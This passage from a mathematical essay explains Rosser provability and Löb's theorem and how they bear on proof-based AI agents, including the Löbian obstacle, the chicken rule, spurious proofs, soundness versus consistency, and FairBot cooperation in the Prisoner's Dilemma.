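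The question is harder for natural orderings. In *Rosser sentences*, a 2003 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Solovay wrote that the joint paper doesn't help answer it. He gave two examples, PA with the coding in Stephen Kleene's textbook and PA with the coding in Joseph Shoenfield's. He didn't know whether all Rosser sentences are equivalent in either case, or even whether the two cases have the same answer. In *881*, a 2021 message to the same list, Aguilera wrote that, to his knowledge, the question was still open for Gödel's own proof predicate.

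### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent that must prove its actions are acceptable before taking them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent controls a power grid and takes an action only after proving, in its theory S, that the action is safe. It is considering handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses S.

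Before it does so, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if S proves "b is safe". To conclude that b is in fact safe, it needs

□(b is safe) → b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, S proves this only if S already proves that b is safe. If S proved it for every possible action, S would prove that every action is safe, including any that would bring down the grid. So the agent can't approve the successor on these grounds, even though they have the same standards.

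The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, PA proves the consistency of IΣ₁, which restricts induction to simple formulas. But the successor would need a still weaker theory for its own successor, and each generation could prove less than the one before.

### Rosser provability does not remove the obstacle

Since Löb's theorem fails for Rosser provability, it is natural to ask whether the successor could use that instead. It would take an action only if it found a proof that the action is safe before finding any proof that it is not. If S is consistent, the successor would act on exactly the same theorems as before, but the agent would now have to prove

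□ᴿ(b is safe) → b is safe.

A short argument shows that S can't prove this kind of implication for every sentence. The argument does not come from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, but it needs only Rosser's theorem and the observation, which Blanck makes, that R is the Gödel sentence for Rosser provability. In other words, S proves

R ↔ ¬□ᴿR.

If S also proved □ᴿR → R, it would prove that R holds whether or not R is Rosser-provable. S would therefore prove R, which is impossible if S is consistent. The argument uses neither D2 nor D3, so choosing a different ordering of proofs doesn't help.

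It also doesn't depend on Rosser's particular definition. Take any formula P that satisfies D1, and let D be a sentence that S proves equivalent to ¬P(D). If S proved P(D) → D, it would prove D, and then P(D) by D1. But S would also prove ¬P(D), which is equivalent to D, so S would be inconsistent. So no definition of provability that satisfies D1 lets a consistent theory prove that everything provable is true. Löb's theorem adds that, for ordinary provability, S can't prove the implication for *any* sentence that it doesn't prove.

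Rosser provability allows some exceptions, but the known ones are of little use to the agent. S proves □ᴿφ → φ whenever it refutes φ, which would help only with actions that S can already prove unsafe. Kurahashi found a Rosser predicate for which S proves □ᴿφ → φ only if it proves or refutes φ, so there are no other exceptions for that predicate. With other Rosser predicates, S can prove the implication for some undecided sentences. One example is the negation of a Rosser sentence belonging to a different ordering, but the negation is false, so the agent would have no reason to want it certified.

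Restricting the requirement to a simple class of safety claims may not be enough either. R is a claim that every number has some property that a computer can check. "The grid never exceeds its limits" has the same form if we number the moments and a computer can check each one. So S can't prove the implication for all claims of this form.

The agent could instead adopt all the implications □ᴿφ → φ as new axioms. They are true if S is sound, and they follow from the corresponding axioms for ordinary provability, because everything Rosser-provable is provable. Kogure and Kurahashi (2023), in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, cite Sergei Goryachev's result that the two sets of axioms are equally strong exactly when S with the Rosser axioms proves Con(S). Whether it does depends on the Rosser predicate. In either case, the new theory has its own Rosser sentence, so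 the argument above applies to it again. The agent could then approve a successor that uses the old S, but not one that uses the new theory.

Later work has tried to avoid the obstacle by changing how the agent reasons. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of requiring proofs. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties over time.

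## Which assumption a proof-based agent needs: soundness or consistency

The power-grid agent had to prove that an action was safe before taking it. Other proof-based agents compare their options by looking for proofs of what each action would lead to. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov designed one in 2011, which Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, tests on Newcomb's problem. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, evaluates a policy by asking what follows if the agent's algorithm always follows it.)

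In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box (action 1) or take both that box and another that always holds 1,000 (action 2). A predictor puts 1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts action 1, and otherwise leaves it empty. In Slepnev's version, the program for the world makes the prediction by running the agent's own code, so the prediction is always right. Action 1 therefore pays 1,000,000 and action 2 pays 1,000.

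The agent has the source code of the world and of itself. It also has a theory S, such as PA, and an oracle that tells it whether S proves a given sentence. Write A = 1 for "the agent takes action 1" and W = 1,000 for "the world pays 1,000". The agent does the following:

1. For each action a in turn, it asks whether S proves A ≠ a. If so, it takes a at once.
2. For each action a, it finds a payoff u such that S proves A = a → W = u. If it finds none for some action, it gives up.
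3. It takes the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Nesov had stated it a few months earlier: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity."

### Spurious proofs

The agent needs this strange rule because without step 1 it could choose the smaller payoff. Suppose it skips step 1 and faces a simpler choice between taking 5 and taking 10. If S proves A ≠ 10, it also proves A = 10 → W = 0, because a conditional follows from the negation of its first part. If the agent finds this proof before the proof of A = 10 → W = 10, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.

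*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to show how this can happen. Suppose S proves A = 5. Then S proves A ≠ 10, and so A = 10 → W = 0. The agent finds this proof and takes the 5. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves □(A = 5) → A = 5. By Löb's theorem, S proves A = 5, and the agent takes the 5.

The argument works only if S can prove that the agent would find the proof of W = 0 before the proof of W = 10, which requires information about the order of the search. Without this condition, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the 10.

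Every theorem in this example is true. The agent doesn't take the 10, so "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true. The agent can therefore make the wrong choice even if S is sound.

Preferring shorter proofs doesn't solve the problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, describes an agent that acts on any valid proof that some action is best. Another program searches for a proof that taking the 5 pays 5 and that not taking it pays at most 5, and gives the agent any such proof it finds. If the program found one, the agent would take the 5, which would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This spurious proof doesn't require calculating what the 10 would have paid, so if the world program does a long calculation before paying 10, the genuine proof gets longer but the spurious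 one stays about the same length.

The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs by making the agent take any action that S proves it won't take. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem S proved A = 1 → W = 42. S also proves from the world program that A = 1 → W = 1,000,000, so it would prove A ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent take action 1, so S would have proved something false. If S is sound, this can't happen for either action, so the agent finds only the real payoffs and takes action 1.

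### From "inconsistent" to "unsound"

Slepnev originally wrote that a proof of A ≠ 1 would make S inconsistent, but he changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader named Misha objected. The difference matters because a consistent theory can prove false statements. Whether the original wording was right depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions.

Suppose the agent checks action 1 first. If S proves A ≠ 1, S also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that step 1 makes the agent take action 1. So S also proves A = 1 and is inconsistent. Consistency is therefore enough to rule out a proof of A ≠ 1 in S.

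Consistency isn't enough for action 2. The agent takes action 2 under the chicken rule only if S proves A ≠ 2 and doesn't prove A ≠ 1. To get a contradiction, S would have to prove A = 2, which requires proving that S doesn't prove A ≠ 1. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that S doesn't prove some sentence amounts to proving Con(S). By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S can't do this. The reader made the same point, with the two actions in the opposite order, in the comment that prompted Slepnev's correction.

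Let S be U, the consistent but unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA), and let U describe the oracle correctly, as answering "yes" exactly when a proof in U exists. Then:

1. U proves that every sentence has a proof in U, including A ≠ 1.
2. U therefore proves that the agent takes action 1 at the first check. So it proves A = 1, and hence A ≠ 2.
3. If PA is consistent, so is U, and U doesn't prove A ≠ 1. The oracle answers "no" for action 1.
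4. The oracle answers "yes" for action 2. The agent takes it and gets 1,000.

U has proved the false sentence A = 1 without contradicting itself. It is wrong about the oracle's answer for action 1, and no finite search through proofs can refute that mistake.

The comments on the post give the general result for two actions. If S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, the agent takes whichever action it checks second. Conversely, if S is consistent and proves A ≠ 2, then S proves its own inconsistency. S can verify its proof of A ≠ 2, so it proves that the agent would take action 2 if it got past the first check. Since S also proves A ≠ 2, it proves that the agent doesn't get past the first check, and therefore that S proves A ≠ 1. S can also prove that proving A ≠ 1 would make it inconsistent, so it proves its own inconsistency.

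With two actions, the agent doesn't need S to be sound. It is enough that S is consistent and doesn't prove its own inconsistency, which is also exactly when S leaves its Gödel sentence G undecided. The commenters considered only two actions, but repeating their argument for a third gives the stronger condition that S must not even prove that S proves its own inconsistency.

### Acting on the first proof

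Rosser's comparison of proofs removes the extra condition here too. The following version of the agent combines Slepnev and Nesov's agent with the argument in Rosser's proof, but the combination is not theirs.

We can replace step 1 with a single question to the oracle: does S prove A ≠ a for at least one action a? If so, the agent checks the numbers in order from 0 until it reaches the code of such a proof, then takes the action a for which that is a proof of A ≠ a.

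Suppose S proves such a sentence, and the smallest code of any such proof is 700, which codes a proof of A ≠ 2. The agent then takes action 2. S can prove, case by case for the numbers from 0 to 700, that 700 codes a proof of A ≠ 2 and that no smaller number codes a proof against either action. So S proves both A = 2 and A ≠ 2, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies if the first proof is against action 1, and it works for any finite number of actions.

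A consistent S therefore proves neither A ≠ 1 nor A ≠ 2. It can't prove a wrong payoff for either action, since it would then also prove that the agent doesn't take that action. The agent finds the real payoffs, takes action 1 and gets 1,000,000, even if S is U.

U still proves that there are proofs against both actions, so it also proves that the agent acts on whichever proof comes first, but it doesn't prove which one that is. In U, A = 1 is equivalent to the statement that the first proof of A ≠ 1 comes before the first proof of A ≠ 2. Since A ≠ 2 is equivalent to A = 1, A = 1 corresponds to the Rosser sentence R. Like R, it is true but U can't prove it.

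Consistency protects the agent only from proofs that rule out its own actions. The agent also needs S to prove the correct payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, S can calculate them from the world program. But suppose action 1 paid 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always paid 5. U would prove from its false axiom that action 1 pays 0, so the agent would take action 2. No rule about the order of proofs would prevent this, because nothing the agent does contradicts that axiom.

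The closest published version is *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023), which explicitly uses "Rosser's trick" and needs no oracle. For each action a, its agent searches proofs in order of length until it finds one that gives a payoff for a. If it finds a proof of A ≠ a along the way, it takes a. If PA is consistent and the agent finds the payoff in a proof of length n, then PA has no proof of A ≠ a of length n or less. If there were such a proof, the agent would take a, and PA could prove A = a by reproducing the agent's finite run up to that point.

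This rules out only short refutations. The agent's run is finite, so PA eventually proves which action the agent takes and thereby refutes the others. A spurious payoff could also have a shorter proof than the real one, and the agent would then accept it. The post suggests searching a little further for refutations, for example up to length n + 100. A later note in the post acknowledges that the chicken rule already existed, as Nesov had pointed out in a comment.

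### Does the order of proofs matter?

Slepnev had already objected to rules based on the length of proofs. One reader of the 2011 post suggested ignoring A = a → W = u if A ≠ a or W = u had a shorter proof. Slepnev replied that someone could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead the agent into traps based on Löb's theorem. Any proof that the agent behaves correctly would then have to rely on the details of how proofs are ordered, and he saw no way to reason formally about that ordering.

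This objection applies to the 2023 agent, because the order of proofs determines which payoff it accepts. It doesn't apply to the agent that acts on the first proof against any action, because that agent's guarantee holds for any ordering in which each proof has only finitely many others before it. If S is consistent, there are no proofs against any action to order. The ordering can still affect what S proves about the agent, much as Guaspari and Solovay found that it affects whether Rosser sentences are equivalent.

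### Can an agent do without the chicken rule?

Benson-Tilsen studied agents that have no separate chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a known order and stores the first one that S proves. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. The actual payoff depends only on the action taken, and S can prove what it is.

For each action, the agent stores either the real payoff or the first one on its list. If S proves a wrong payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that action. S therefore proves every payoff for that action, including the first on the list, so the agent stores that one.

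In the choice between 5 and 10, suppose the list for the 10 starts with 0 and the list for the 5 starts with 1. If S proved A ≠ 10, the agent would store 0 for the 10 and either 1 or 5 for the 5, so it would take the 5. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10, and the agent takes the 5.

Benson-Tilsen shows that only one kind of list guarantees the best outcome in every such world. The first entry for each action must be at least as high as any possible payoff, so it could be infinity, for instance. Since no actual payoff is infinite, S can prove that an action has an infinite payoff only by proving that the agent doesn't take it. The agent would then choose an action with an infinite stored payoff, which is the chicken rule in another form. *Troll Bridge* describes a similar agent, which takes the action with the highest provable payoff, and calls the approach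 "proof-based decision theory".

The proof assumes that PA is sound, and consistency would not be enough. Benson-Tilsen's agent breaks ties in favour of the action with the higher number. Suppose it has two actions and uses the consistent but unsound theory U. U proves that both actions have infinite payoffs and that the agent therefore takes action 2, so U proves A ≠ 1. But the real agent stores infinity only for action 1, so it takes action 1 whatever its actual payoff.

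Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the chicken rule either. The agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

### Agents with a limited search

A program that can run has no oracle, so it has to stop searching at some point. Suppose the original agent looks only for proofs of up to a million symbols. Its chicken rule is now a finite computation, and consistency is enough whatever order the agent checks the actions in. If the agent found a short proof of A ≠ 2 after finding none of A ≠ 1, S could reproduce both searches and prove A = 2, making S inconsistent. This holds even for U, which can't prove anything false about proofs of up to a million symbols.

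Slepnev faced a similar question about a program that searches for proofs about itself up to a given length and, if it finds one, makes the proved statement false. His argument assumed that the theory was consistent and concluded that the program would find no proofs. When a reader asked whether this step needed soundness, Slepnev agreed and removed it, since the rest of the argument didn't rely on it. The next step needed only consistency, because if the program found a proof, the theory could simulate the program and prove the opposite.

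But such a simulation can take a very long proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that proving a search has failed can take more symbols than the search allowed. Its example is a program that looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If S is sound, the program can't find such a proof, so it defects. If S could always prove within k symbols that such a search had failed, it could also prove within k symbols that the program defects, but then the program would have found that proof and cooperated.

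### Cooperation relies on Löb's theorem

The best-known results about proof-based agents concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it might seem that they would defect because each cooperates only after finding a proof about the other. Critch writes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

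Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". S can prove that if φ has a proof, the FairBots will find the proofs they need and cooperate. So S proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument in an appendix.

This version of FairBot can search forever. Critch's version stops at proofs of length k, so it needs a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Suppose S proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. If f grows fast enough, then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. So two FairBots with a high enough limit on proof length cooperate. This argument doesn't use Rosser's theorem, and replacing ordinary provability with Rosser provability would undermine it, because Löb's theorem fails for Rosser provability. *Math for AI safety* (Levine,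 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

An opponent exploits FairBot if it defects while FairBot cooperates. Levine rules this out for the version with unlimited proof search by assuming soundness, meaning that PA proves only true statements about what the programs do. If FairBot's proof search is limited and its opponent always halts, consistency is enough. If the opponent defected, S could prove this by reproducing the opponent's run, which would contradict FairBot's proof that the opponent cooperates.

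But suppose FairBot uses U, and its opponent consults an oracle and defects if PA is consistent. U proves that PA is inconsistent and therefore that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, while the opponent defects because PA is consistent. Rosser's method doesn't help here, because U's false theorem is about the opponent, and FairBot can't refute it by changing its own action.

Duclaux and colleagues assume soundness throughout. They used the proof checker Lean to check their results for programs with limited proof searches. They also settled what happens when DupocBot, their name for FairBot with a limited proof search, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since no opponent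 can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues could not settle what DupocBot does against CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search for such a proof fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to find a proof of that failure within the same limit. If it can, then S can prove in about n symbols that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. S proves this for each n, but as far as they know, it is an open question whether any of the proofs is that short.
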